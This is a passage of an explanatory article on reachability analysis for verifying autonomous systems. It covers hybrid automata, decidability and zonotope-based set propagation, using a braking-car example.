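# Reachability analysis for checking the safety of autonomous systems, and its limits for human values

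## What does reachability analysis compute, and what does its answer prove?

Reachability analysis is a mathematical method for checking whether a system can get into a condition that its designers have forbidden. It starts from a model of the system, a range of starting conditions, and bounds on whatever is uncertain. It then computes every condition the system could be in during some period and checks whether any of them are forbidden. Engineers apply it to self-driving cars, aircraft, robots, power grids, electronic circuits and medical devices. A successful check covers all cases within the stated bounds, including those nobody thought to try.

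### States, disturbances and reachable sets

The state of a system is the list of numbers and modes that describes it at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough; a more detailed model would add the heading, or whether the car is accelerating or braking. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes over time, usually a differential equation. Some influences on this change are unknown in advance, such as wind, road grip or the exact response of the brakes. Together they are called the disturbance, and the analyst gives it a range instead of a single value. The disturbance can vary from moment to moment but always stays within that range, and the analysis assigns no probabilities to its values.

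Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write such a system as

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), w(t)), with w(t) ∈ W,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, w the disturbance, and W the bounded set of values open to the disturbance. A starting state x₀ and a complete history of the disturbance together determine one trajectory, whose state at time t is ξ(t, x₀, w). The reachable set at time t, from a set X₀ of starting states, contains the states that all these trajectories have arrived at:

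R(t) = { ξ(t, x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and w(s) ∈ W for every s from 0 to t }.

The reachable tube over the interval from 0 to T is the union of the reachable sets at every time in the interval:

R([0, T]) = ⋃ R(t), for t from 0 to T.

The reachable set contains the states that trajectories can be in at a single time. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* defines the reachable tube as every state the trajectories have passed through up to that time. If a car crosses a pedestrian's path at two seconds and is clear of it by three, the reachable set at three seconds would not include the crossing, but the tube would.

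The analysis also needs an unsafe set, which contains the states that the system must never enter. A requirement of this form is called a safety property, a term that comes from software. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) described a safety property as the requirement that a program never enters an unacceptable state. One of its examples is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) at the same moment. A similar safety property for traffic is that two vehicles are never in a junction at the same moment, while the requirement that a car eventually arrives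 is a liveness property.

Safety verification then reduces to checking that the reachable sets and the unsafe regions have no state in common (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026).

### A braking car

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when it starts to brake. Its exact braking rate is unknown but stays between 6 and 8 m/s². The state consists of the distance covered since braking began and the current speed, so the only starting state is 0 m and 20 m/s. The braking rate is the disturbance, with W = [6, 8]. An obstacle stands 40 m ahead, so the unsafe set contains every state with a distance of 40 m or more.

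After one second the car has covered between 16 and 17 m and its speed lies between 12 and 14 m/s. After two seconds the ranges are 24 to 28 m and 4 to 8 m/s. The reachable set does not contain every combination of those numbers: a car that still travels at 8 m/s after two seconds must have braked at 6 m/s² throughout, and so must have covered exactly 28 m. (Once the speed reaches zero a different rule applies, under which the car stays where it is. Engineers call models that switch between rules in this way hybrid automata.)

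A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before stopping. From 20 m/s, that distance is 400/16 = 25 m at 8 m/s² and 400/12 = 33.3 m at 6 m/s². If the rate varies between these limits, the car stops between those two distances. The tube therefore ends at 33.3 m and shares no state with the unsafe set, which proves that the car cannot hit the obstacle under any of the infinitely many braking histories within the limits.

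Now suppose that the initial speed may be anything from 20 to 22 m/s. The worst-case stopping distance becomes 484/12 = 40.3 m, and the proof fails. Here the danger is real, since a car that starts at 22 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² is still moving at 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace, when it reaches the obstacle. The check treats this low-speed collision the same as a crash at full speed, because it only tests whether a state is in the unsafe set.

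Both results concern the model. Mitchell likewise defines safety analysis as checking whether the mathematical model can enter the unsafe states. If rain cuts the braking rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The first proof is still correct for its model, but that model no longer describes the car.

The calculation so far runs forward in time from the starting states and checks whether any trajectory enters the unsafe set. A backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and traces trajectories back in time to find the states that could lead to a collision. When a controller can still act, the analysis instead finds the states from which the controller can no longer prevent a collision.

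### What an inexact answer can prove

The braking car has a formula for its stopping distance, but most systems of interest have no such formula. Even for linear systems, the best understood class, the exact reachable set can be computed only in rare special cases. Software tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of the states in the overlap.

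The same car shows both outcomes. An engineer who does not know the stopping formula could bound the distance in one-second steps, assuming that the car holds for each whole second the highest speed it could have had at the start of that second. Those speeds are 20, 14, 8 and 2 m/s, which gives a bound of 44 m. The obstacle is at 40 m, so the check reports a possible collision. This is a false alarm, since the car stops within 33.3 m. With half-second steps, the bound falls to 38.5 m, which proves that the car stops before the obstacle.

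| Step used in the calculation | Bound on distance, start at 20 m/s | Bound on distance, start at up to 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 44.0 m (not proved) | 52.0 m (not proved) |
| 0.5 s | 38.5 m (proved safe) | 46.0 m (not proved) |
| 0.25 s | 35.9 m (proved safe) | 43.1 m (not proved) |
| Exact | 33.3 m (proved safe) | 40.3 m (unsafe) |

The right-hand column matters more for trust in the method. Every bound in it is above the true worst case of 40.3 m, and would be for any other step size. An over-approximation can therefore raise a false alarm about a safe car, but it cannot certify a car that might collide. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies the method to electricity grids, calls a certificate of this kind "sound and one-sided".

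In the set-based methods that Althoff and colleagues survey, the error depends on the time step and on the size of the set of starting states. An analyst can in principle make both as small as desired, but shrinking them takes computing time. In practice the analyst stops at some point, and a failed check may then remain unexplained.

*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, gives a medical example. A control algorithm sets the insulin infusion of a patient with type 1 diabetes using a noisy glucose sensor, while meals and exercise disturb the patient's blood sugar. The analysis covered two versions of the algorithm over 24 hours. It proved that blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl with one version but could not prove this for the other. The second version may still keep glucose below 260, because the computed set is an over-approximation and can include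 levels the patient would never reach. An over-approximation also does not yield a concrete trajectory that ends in the unsafe set, so this kind of tool cannot settle the question by showing a case where glucose exceeds the limit.

Proving a system unsafe requires an under-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the true reachable set, so the system can reach every state in it. If this set overlaps the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. If it does not, the system could be safe or unsafe. For the car with the uncertain starting speed, checking only starts of up to 21 m/s gives a worst-case stopping distance of 36.8 m and no collision, but leaves starts between 21 and 22 m/s unchecked. Checking the single case of a 22 m/s start with steady braking at 6 m/s² is enough to show that the car can crash.

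Some tools use over-approximations and under-approximations together. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that computes an over-approximation whose distance from the exact set stays below a chosen error, and extracts an under-approximation from it. The algorithm then tightens both until either the over-approximation no longer overlaps the unsafe set, which proves safety, or the under-approximation overlaps it, which disproves safety. This removes much of the ambiguity of a failed check, but only for linear systems. Over-approximations remain more common, and for any system, a failed check with an over-approximation alone means only that safety was not proved.

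### Why not simulate?

Industry mostly relies on simulation and testing instead. A simulation picks one starting state and one history of the disturbance, then follows the single resulting trajectory. If that trajectory ends in a collision, this shows that the system is unsafe, and Mitchell notes that simulation is the usual way to disprove safety. Proving safety is harder because it requires a guarantee about all trajectories, and a continuous system has infinitely many.

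Sampling can easily miss the braking car's collisions. When the starting speed is between 20 and 22 m/s, the car can collide only if it starts above 21.9 m/s and brakes at 6.05 m/s² or less. If a simulator draws the speed and a constant braking rate evenly from their ranges, about one run in 1,750 ends in a collision, so a batch of 1,000 runs is more likely than not to contain none.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a model with four modes, three continuous variables and a disturbance that varies between −0.25 and 0.25. They ran 5,000 simulations from random starting states, and only 6 reached one particular mode. The example doesn't mark that mode as dangerous, but a fault that occurred only there could have appeared in at most six runs. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to reveal a safety violation that a more exhaustive approach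 found quite easily. That many clean runs show that the failure is rare among cases sampled the way the simulator samples them, but the cases that arise in the world may be distributed differently, and an adversary would certainly choose them differently.

Simulating only the planned path is an even weaker check. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Verification*, a project at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, deals with cars that plan a path ahead and then follow it, using feedback control to correct their errors. Even if a path is free of collisions when the car follows it perfectly, a deviation within the expected errors may take the car out of its lane. Given bounds on starting states, disturbances and sensor noise, the project's analysis detects any such deviation that the model allows.

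Simulation is still useful for finding failures. Falsification is a form of simulation that searches for a failing run instead of sampling at random, typically by steering each new run closer to the unsafe set. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, consider it effective for finding bugs but place it among the methods with weaker guarantees. Chen and Sankaranarayanan judge that it has had more success in industry than exhaustive verification. This is plausible, because engineers get a specific failure to replay and fix, and falsification can work with models too complicated for set computations. But when the search finds no failure, one may still exist.

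### From programs to vehicles

The method grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. In 1977 Lamport was concerned with programs made of several processes running at once, whose steps can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field of model checking in 1981, as their *Turing Lecture* recounts. A model checker is an algorithm that decides whether an abstract model of hardware or software satisfies a formal requirement, and returns a failing execution if it does not. Many model checkers work by computing reachable states, and the hardware industry now uses model checkers extensively. Vehicles are harder to check, because their position and speed vary continuously and no algorithm can visit every value one by one. In the 1990s computer scientists and control engineers extended the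 approach to continuous systems and to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. *HyTech* (Henzinger, Ho and Wong Toi, 1997) presented an early tool for a restricted class of these systems with simple dynamics. Althoff and colleagues date the first tools for nontrivial continuous dynamics, Checkmate and d/dt, to the early 2000s.

### Meeting a specification and choosing one

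A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. In the braking example, the only requirement is that the distance covered stays below 40 m. Reachability analysis can prove that the model meets this specification, but it can't show that the specification is the right one, even with a finer time step or a faster computer.

Program verification has the same gap. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a program that is required to sort a list, but whose specification states only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. Verification does not catch such mismatches. The paper's benchmark includes 182 cases in Dafny, a programming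 language with a built-in verifier, where the specification and the plain-language requirement disagree, and all 182 pass verification.

As with the empty list, a car can satisfy its requirement without behaving as intended. A car that never leaves the garage stays below 40 m, as does one that brakes so hard that its standing passengers fall over, or one that always stops ten centimetres short of a pedestrian. To exclude these, an engineer has to write further requirements, and has to decide how hard is too hard and how close is too close before the analysis can check them.

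## How is a vehicle described as a hybrid system, and can reachability always be decided?

The braking car followed one rule while it moved and another once it stood still. A real vehicle's software changes the rules more often. A car cruises until it detects an obstacle, keeps its speed for a moment while the computer and the brakes respond, and then slows down. A hybrid automaton describes these phases and the switches between them in one model.

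### The parts of the model

*Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines a hybrid automaton by a finite set of locations, which are its discrete modes, and a finite set of real-valued variables. A state (ℓ, x) consists of the current location ℓ and the current values x of the variables. Each location has a flow, usually a differential equation, which determines how the variables change there, and an invariant, a condition the variables must satisfy while the automaton stays there. Jumps connect the locations. Each jump has a guard, the condition for taking it, and a reset, which determines the values of the variables afterwards. The model also specifies the initial states and, for a safety check, the unsafe ones.

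Doyen and colleagues allow only polynomial constraints with rational coefficients in all these parts. A tool must at least be able to test whether a given state is an initial state, but for some well-defined sets, such as the Mandelbrot set, no program can do this.

Three variables are enough to model a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s: the distance d to the obstacle in metres, the speed v in metres per second, and a clock c that advances by one every second in all locations. The car begins to react 50 m from the obstacle and, after a half-second delay, brakes at 6 m/s².

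| Location | Flow | Invariant | Guard of the jump out | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | ḋ = −v, v̇ = 0 | d ≥ 50 | d ≤ 50, to React | c := 0 |
| React | ḋ = −v, v̇ = 0 | c ≤ 0.5 | c ≥ 0.5, to Brake | none |
| Brake | ḋ = −v, v̇ = −6 | v ≥ 0 | v ≤ 0, to Stopped | none |
| Stopped | ḋ = 0, v̇ = 0 | none | none | none |

A run of the automaton alternates between continuous motion and jumps:

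(ℓ₀, x₀) → (ℓ₀, ξ₀(δ₀)) → (ℓ₁, x₁) → (ℓ₁, ξ₁(δ₁)) → …

Here δᵢ is the time the automaton spends in location ℓᵢ, and ξᵢ is the trajectory of the variables during that time. The run must begin in an initial state. Each trajectory must follow the flow of its location and satisfy the invariant throughout. Each jump must start from values that satisfy its guard and end at values that agree with its reset and satisfy the invariant of the new location. A state is reachable if it lies on some run.

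If the car starts 100 m from the obstacle, it cruises for 2.5 seconds until d is 50. It then covers 10 m while reacting and 33.3 m while braking, and stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle, 6.3 seconds after the start.

*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) includes the same sum in a formula for safe distance. The formula is adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal for deciding which car is to blame for a collision, and also allows for a car that speeds up during its response time. If this car could accelerate at 2 m/s² for that half second, it would need 47 m instead of 43.3 m and would stop only 3 m short. Roohi and colleagues write out the full policy for any finite number of cars on a straight road, each of which observes the others with a delay. A hybrid automaton for one car fits in a small table, but they could not state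 their traffic problems in any of the nine verification tools they list, and they explain why.

### When a jump may happen and when it must

An automaton whose variables satisfy a guard may jump, or it may stay where it is while the invariant holds. Althoff and colleagues call this "may" semantics. Under "must" semantics, the automaton jumps as soon as it can. Most reachability tools use may semantics, while most simulation tools use must semantics.

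The car model therefore needs the invariant of Cruise, d ≥ 50. Without it, one of the runs stays in Cruise all the way to 0 m and hits the obstacle at full speed, because the guard allows the car to leave Cruise from 50 m onward but doesn't force it to. With the invariant, no time can pass in Cruise once the car is at 50 m. The guard becomes true at the same point, so every run that continues must jump there.

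A gap between guard and invariant can represent uncertainty about when a switch happens. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, describes a thermostat whose guard allows the heater to switch on once the temperature is below 19 degrees and whose invariant requires it to do so by 18 degrees. Similarly, the car's invariant could become d ≥ 45 if its sensor might detect the obstacle late. The car would then begin to react between 50 and 45 m from the obstacle and stop between 6.7 and 1.7 m short of it. With an invariant of d ≥ 40, some runs would end in a collision. A simulator that applies must semantics to the same model would always switch at 50 m and show a margin of 6.7 m.

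Invariants can also make a faulty model look safe. Suppose an engineer mistakenly sets the guard of Cruise to d ≤ 49 and leaves the invariant at d ≥ 50. At 50 m the car can neither stay in Cruise nor leave it, so every run ends there. The reachable set contains no collision and the safety check succeeds, although the car never brakes. Henzinger calls an automaton nonzeno if it can never prevent time from continuing forever, and notes that only nonzeno designs can exist in reality. A safety proof for a vehicle therefore also needs a check that the model is nonzeno. Two nonzeno automata may still prevent time from advancing when they run together.

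### Computing the reachable states

The algorithm for hybrid automata works with pairs (ℓ, P), where P is a whole set of values for the variables in location ℓ. It uses two operations. The continuous successors of (ℓ, P) are all states that the automaton can reach from P by letting time pass in ℓ. The jump successors are all states in which it can arrive by one jump. Althoff and colleagues describe a widely used version, which keeps a waiting list of pairs still to process and a second list of everything found so far:

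1. Compute the continuous successors of the initial states in each location, and put the resulting pairs on both lists.
2. Take a pair (ℓ, P) off the waiting list.
3. For each jump out of ℓ, compute the jump successors P′ in the new location ℓ′. If P′ is not empty and the second list does not already contain it, compute its continuous successors P″ and add (ℓ′, P″) to both lists.
4. Stop if the waiting list is empty. Otherwise return to step 2.

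A tool can compare each new pair with the unsafe set during the search. For a car that starts between 80 and 100 m away and may begin to react between 50 and 45 m, the first pair covers distances from 100 down to 45 m in Cruise. The car then enters React at 45 to 50 m, Brake at 35 to 40 m, and Stopped at 1.7 to 6.7 m. Stopped has no jumps out, so the waiting list is empty after four pairs. No pair contains a distance of zero, which proves the car safe in this model.

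The containment check in step 3 prevents the algorithm from exploring the same states repeatedly. An exact check would have to compare P′ with the union of all earlier sets in that location, which takes a lot of computation, so tools often compare it with one earlier set at a time. Such a tool would explore a new set from 2 to 9 m even if earlier sets from 0 to 6 m and 5 to 10 m already covered it. This alone could in principle keep the algorithm running forever, but Althoff and colleagues consider it a minor problem in practice. The two successor operations take most of the computing time.

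Even with an exact check, the algorithm may never finish. Doyen and colleagues give the example of a system with an unbounded counter, which enters a new state at every step. The same can happen without a counter. Suppose a car stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle, creeps forward over half the remaining distance, stops again, and repeats this forever. Its distance from the obstacle at each stop is 6.7 m, 3.3 m, 1.7 m, 0.8 m and so on. Each stop is a new state, so the waiting list never becomes empty, although the car never touches the obstacle.

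Widening forces the calculation to end by deleting any constraint that has loosened from one round to the next. For the creeping car, the lower limit on the distance loosens in every round, so widening deletes it. The calculation can then finish, but the enlarged set includes a distance of zero, which causes a false alarm.

If a tool computes the successors exactly and the system is unsafe, the algorithm eventually finds an unsafe state. If the system is safe, the algorithm may run forever without confirming that it is safe, which is why Doyen and colleagues call it a semi-algorithm. While the algorithm is running, nobody can tell whether it will ever find a collision.

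### Requirements about the order of events

So far, the unsafe set contains only positions of the car, but many requirements also concern what happened earlier. Suppose a stop line replaces the obstacle, and the car must stop before the line and wait two seconds before driving on. If the car is now 3 m past the line and moving at 5 m/s, we cannot tell from its position and speed whether it obeyed this rule.

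To tell these cases apart, an engineer adds a second automaton, called a monitor, whose location records the relevant history. The monitor for this rule starts in a location called Approaching. If d reaches zero while the monitor is in Approaching, it can jump to a location called Bad. When the car comes to rest, the monitor jumps to Waiting and sets a clock w to zero. If the car drives off while w is below 2, the monitor jumps to Bad. If the car drives off later, the monitor jumps to Done, where crossing the line is allowed. The car obeys the rule if no reachable state has the monitor in Bad, so checking the rule is an ordinary reachability question.

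Parallel composition combines the two automata into one. Henzinger defines it using named events on the jumps. If an event belongs to both automata, they must jump together, and if it belongs to only one, the other stays where it is. Time advances equally in both. The car's braking automaton would need a "stop" event on its jump to Stopped, and another location for driving off, entered by a jump with a "start" event.

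Henzinger's example combines a train, a gate and a controller. The train signals its approach 1,000 m from the gate and travels at up to 50 m/s. The gate takes 10 seconds to close. Henzinger asks which reaction delays of the controller ensure that the gate is shut whenever the train is within 10 m. A train at top speed gets that close after 19.8 seconds, so the controller can take up to 9.8 seconds to react.

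Under may semantics, the monitor need not jump to Bad even when the car has broken the rule. This is harmless because the analysis covers all runs, and at least one takes the jump. But a monitor must not have invariants that stop time for the car, since this would remove runs in which the car breaks the rule.

Althoff and colleagues claim only that engineers can sometimes construct a monitor for requirements such as liveness and fairness. "The car eventually stops" is difficult to monitor because a car that has not stopped yet still might, so no finite run breaks the rule. Adding a deadline, as in "the car stops within ten seconds", makes this easier because the monitor then needs only a clock and a jump to Bad.

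### What an algorithm can decide

A class of reachability questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly in a finite number of steps. Even when a class is undecidable, some of its questions can still be easy to answer, as in the car example.

Reachability is undecidable even for one of the simplest classes of hybrid systems. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems in which flat boundaries divide the space of variables into finitely many regions. The velocity is constant within each region, so a trajectory consists of straight segments and changes direction only at the boundaries. They found an algorithm that decides reachability for two variables, and proved that no such algorithm exists for three or more. The reason is that systems with three variables can simulate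 any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems* (1994) proved.

Henzinger's undecidability proof for related classes uses two-counter machines, which are programs whose only memory is two whole numbers. A continuous variable can store the number n as 1/2ⁿ, so halving the variable adds one to the count and doubling it subtracts one. The automaton then reaches the location "halted" exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine whether that happens for all such programs.

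Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, looked for the boundary from the other side. In a rectangular automaton, the rate of change of each variable lies within a fixed interval for each location and does not depend on the other variables. For example, the water in a tank might fall at 2 to 4 cm/s when a valve is in one position and rise at 1 to 3 cm/s when it is in the other. Reachability is decidable for these automata under two conditions:

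- the automaton never compares two variables that have different rate intervals;
- whenever a jump changes a variable's rate interval, it also gives the variable a new value that does not depend on the old one.

An automaton that meets the second condition is called initialized. The algorithm translates an initialized automaton with n variables into an automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, and reachability was already known to be decidable for automata of that kind. Henzinger's 1996 paper explains the main idea, which is to track the lowest and highest values each variable could have.

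Reachability is no longer decidable in general if either condition is dropped. If the automaton may compare variables with different rates, reachability is undecidable even for clocks plus a single variable that runs at a constant rate other than 1. Without the second condition, it is undecidable even for clocks plus a single stopwatch, which is a clock that the automaton can pause and resume.

The car model is not rectangular, because the rate at which d changes depends on v. An engineer could replace the flow of d in Brake with the interval from −20 to 0 m/s, which covers every possible speed. The second condition then requires that the distance on entering Brake not depend on the distance before. This holds if the car always begins to brake at exactly 40 m, but not if it may begin anywhere from 35 to 40 m. In that case, the engineer could reset d to any value in that range on entering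 Brake, which restores decidability but enlarges the reachable set. However, the interval from −20 to 0 m/s is so coarse that it allows the car never to slow down in Brake.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that reachability can be undecidable for nonlinear systems even without switching. According to Doyen and colleagues, whether a rectangular automaton can reach an unsafe state within T seconds is also undecidable in general, despite the time limit. The problem becomes decidable if no variable can both increase and decrease, a condition that would fit a car that only brakes but not one that also accelerates.

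A time limit does not always limit the number of jumps. If a ball's first bounce takes one second and each later bounce takes half as long as the one before, the ball completes infinitely many bounces in two seconds. In *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, Asarin and Maler link this possibility of infinitely many steps in a bounded time to the ability of piecewise-constant systems to encode problems even harder than the halting problem.

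### Does undecidability matter for real machines?

The undecidability proofs depend on variables with unlimited precision. If a count of 40 is stored as a distance of 1/2⁴⁰ m, that distance is smaller than an atom, and no car could measure or control it. Undecidability might therefore seem to be an artefact of the mathematics.

Adding imprecision to the model does not remove this undecidability, however. Henzinger reports that the theory hardly changes when single exact runs are replaced by bundles of nearly identical ones, and Doyen and colleagues say that the undecidability of rectangular automata mostly survives such changes. Another approach is to consider only systems where tiny errors do not change the answer. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, calls a system robust if every point it can reach at every size of perturbation,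 however small, is also reachable without perturbation. Reachability is decidable for robust systems because we can search both for a run that reaches the target and for a size of perturbation at which no run reaches it, and one of the two searches must eventually succeed.

This can still take a lot of computation. Blanc considers systems in which the tolerable error shrinks no faster than a certain rate as the description of the problem grows. Under some further conditions, reachability for these systems is PSPACE-complete, meaning that an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the description, and that it is as hard as any problem solvable within such a memory limit.

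Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, build robustness into the language used to state the problem. Claims to be proved must use strict inequalities such as x > 0, and assumptions must use weak ones such as x ≥ 0. A controller in this language cannot test whether a distance is exactly 50 m, but it can test whether it lies between 49.9 and 50.1 m, which is all a sensor could do anyway. A reachability claim is that some run of the system reaches a given set, for example that a car can collide. Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that every true reachability claim in this language, with no limit on time or the number of jumps, has a proof that a computer can find. Safety is the opposite claim, that no run reaches the set, and the theorem does not guarantee a proof of every true safety claim.

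### Approximation and a limited horizon

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that always stops with a correct yes or no, but a tool can still use an over-approximation and sometimes stop with "not proved". Tools also approximate when they have no exact way to compute successor sets. Exact computation is possible when the rates do not depend on the variables, but Doyen and colleagues know of only approximate methods for flows such as ẋ = 3x − y. The car's ḋ = −v is an exception, because the stopping distance has a formula.

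Most tools also limit how far ahead they look, in seconds or in number of jumps. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give two reasons for a time limit besides the difficulty of the unlimited problem. Engineers often know that any failure will show up within a certain time, and the model may have uncertain parameters that change over time, so it would not stay valid forever anyway. Limiting only the time that the automaton spends in each location is not enough. Althoff and colleagues show that adding a clock that forces a jump every δ seconds imposes this limit on any system without changing its reachable states, but the number of jumps remains unlimited.

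A proof with a ten-second horizon does not rule out a later collision. Ten seconds is enough for the car that starts 100 m away, because it stops after 6.3 seconds and the model has no jump out of Stopped. If the obstacle were another vehicle that could reverse into the car, the proof would not rule out a collision after ten seconds.

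## How is the set of all possible futures computed?

The algorithm for hybrid automata must compute continuous successors, the states that a system can pass through while it stays in one mode. Many tools do this by set propagation, which moves a whole set of states forward in short time steps, as a simulator does with a single state. They over-approximate the set where necessary. Other approaches include Hamilton-Jacobi methods, which solve a partial differential equation on a grid of states.

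### One step for a linear system

In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables, plus a disturbance:

ẋ(t) = Ax(t) + w(t), with w(t) ∈ W.

The matrix A holds the weights. Without a disturbance, the state after δ seconds is e^(Aδ)x. Here e^(Aδ) is the matrix exponential, which has the same series as the ordinary exponential:

e^(Aδ) = I + Aδ + (Aδ)²/2 + (Aδ)³/6 + …

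A tool can compute this matrix once and then use it to move any state forward by δ seconds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe the standard algorithm:

1. Find a set Ω₀ that contains every state the system could be in at any time from 0 to δ.
2. Multiply Ω₀ by e^(Aδ), which moves the whole set δ seconds forward.
3. Add a set V that covers everything the disturbance could do within one step. The result, Ω₁, covers the time from δ to 2δ.
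4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sets cover the whole time horizon.

In symbols, Ωₖ = e^(Aδ)Ωₖ₋₁ ⊕ V. The sign ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other:

P ⊕ Q = { p + q : p ∈ P, q ∈ Q }.

For example, the Minkowski sum of the intervals [1, 3] and [−1, 1] is [0, 4].

Without step 1, the analysis could miss a collision that happens between two time points. Tools usually form the convex hull of the starting set and the set after δ seconds. This hull is the smallest set that contains both and has no dents or holes. They then enlarge it a little, because a trajectory can curve outside it. In Althoff and colleagues' scheme, halving δ roughly halves the error of the whole tube.

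For example, a car starts within 0.5 m of position zero, with a speed between 19 and 21 m/s, and can speed up or slow down at up to 1 m/s². For a step of one second, the matrix exponential adds the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged, so before accounting for acceleration, the position is between 18.5 and 21.5 m. Acceleration can change the speed by up to 1 m/s and the position by up to 0.5 m. Widening both ranges by these amounts gives a position of 18 to 22 m and a speed of 18 to 22 m/s.

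These two ranges form a box, but a car cannot reach two of its corners, 18 m at 22 m/s and 22 m at 18 m/s. A car that has only reached 18 m must have started at −0.5 m with a speed of 19 m/s and slowed down throughout, so it is now travelling at 18 m/s. By the same reasoning, a car that has reached 22 m must be travelling at 22 m/s.

### Zonotopes

A box cannot express this link between position and speed, but a zonotope can. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, which engineers call generators:

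Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : every αᵢ is between −1 and 1 }.

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, a tool multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. To form the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. Steps 2 and 3 need only these two operations.

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the disturbance set V. For the car and a step of one second, the formula yields a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Each pair gives a position in metres, then a speed in metres per second.

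| Stage | Centre | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 20) | (0.5, 0), (0, 1) |
| After multiplying by the matrix exponential | (20, 20) | (0.5, 0), (1, 1) |
| After adding V | (20, 20) | (0.5, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) |

The generator (1, 1) means that a car with a higher starting speed is now both further along and faster. To find the range of positions, we add the sizes of the generators' first numbers, 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2, so the car is within 2 m of the centre at 20 m, which again gives 18 to 22 m. At 18 m, however, the zonotope only contains speeds from 18 to 20 m/s, so it leaves out the impossible corner. It is still an over-approximation, because a car at 18 m can only be going 18 m/s.

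The impossible corners don't matter if we only want to know where the car will be a second later, because the box and the zonotope both give 35.5 to 44.5 m. The corners do matter when a requirement combines position and speed. Suppose the speed limit is 21 m/s up to a sign at 19 m. The box contains a car at 18.5 m doing 21.5 m/s, which would be a violation, so the check fails at that moment, even though the zonotope contains no such state.

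Zonotopes help most when there are many variables. A box in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 corners but needs only 20 generators. According to the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, the computation needed for a Minkowski sum grows in proportion to the number of variables for zonotopes, but exponentially for general polytopes (shapes with flat sides) stored by their sides or corners.

A tool may not need the whole shape. If the unsafe set is every position beyond 40 m, it only has to find the furthest reachable position. The support function gives the furthest extent of a set in a chosen direction. For a zonotope, it is the short sum that gave 22 m above.

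### The wrapping effect

Each enclosure may add only a small error, but the errors can build up over many steps. For example, a system might rotate every state by 45 degrees around the origin in each step, starting from a square with side 1 centred at the origin. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the rotated square in an upright square with side √2, about 1.41. The side grows to 2 after the second step and to 16 after the eighth. Eight rotations make a full circle, so the true set after eight steps is the original square. A zonotope gives exactly this answer, because its two generators rotate with the square and return to where they started.

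This growth is called the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse here. With 360 turns of one degree and a new box after each turn, the final side is about 480 times too long.

Zonotopes avoid this problem at first, but each step adds the generators of V to the list. After 10,000 steps, the car's zonotope would have 20,002 generators, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. To shorten the list, a tool can enclose the zonotope in a slightly larger one with fewer generators, but this brings back the wrapping effect, and smaller steps no longer reliably reduce the error.

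Althoff and colleagues describe a way around this for linear systems whose matrix A stays constant. The tool keeps the effects of the starting set and the disturbance apart:

Zₖ = e^(Aδ)Zₖ₋₁, Vₖ = e^(Aδ)Vₖ₋₁, Yₖ = Yₖ₋₁ ⊕ Vₖ₋₁, Ωₖ = Zₖ ⊕ Yₖ.

The computation begins with Z₀ = Ω₀, V₀ = V and Y₀ = {0}. The matrix now multiplies only Z and V, which never gain generators, while Y collects the disturbances from all steps so far. The result is the same, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

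### Nonlinear systems

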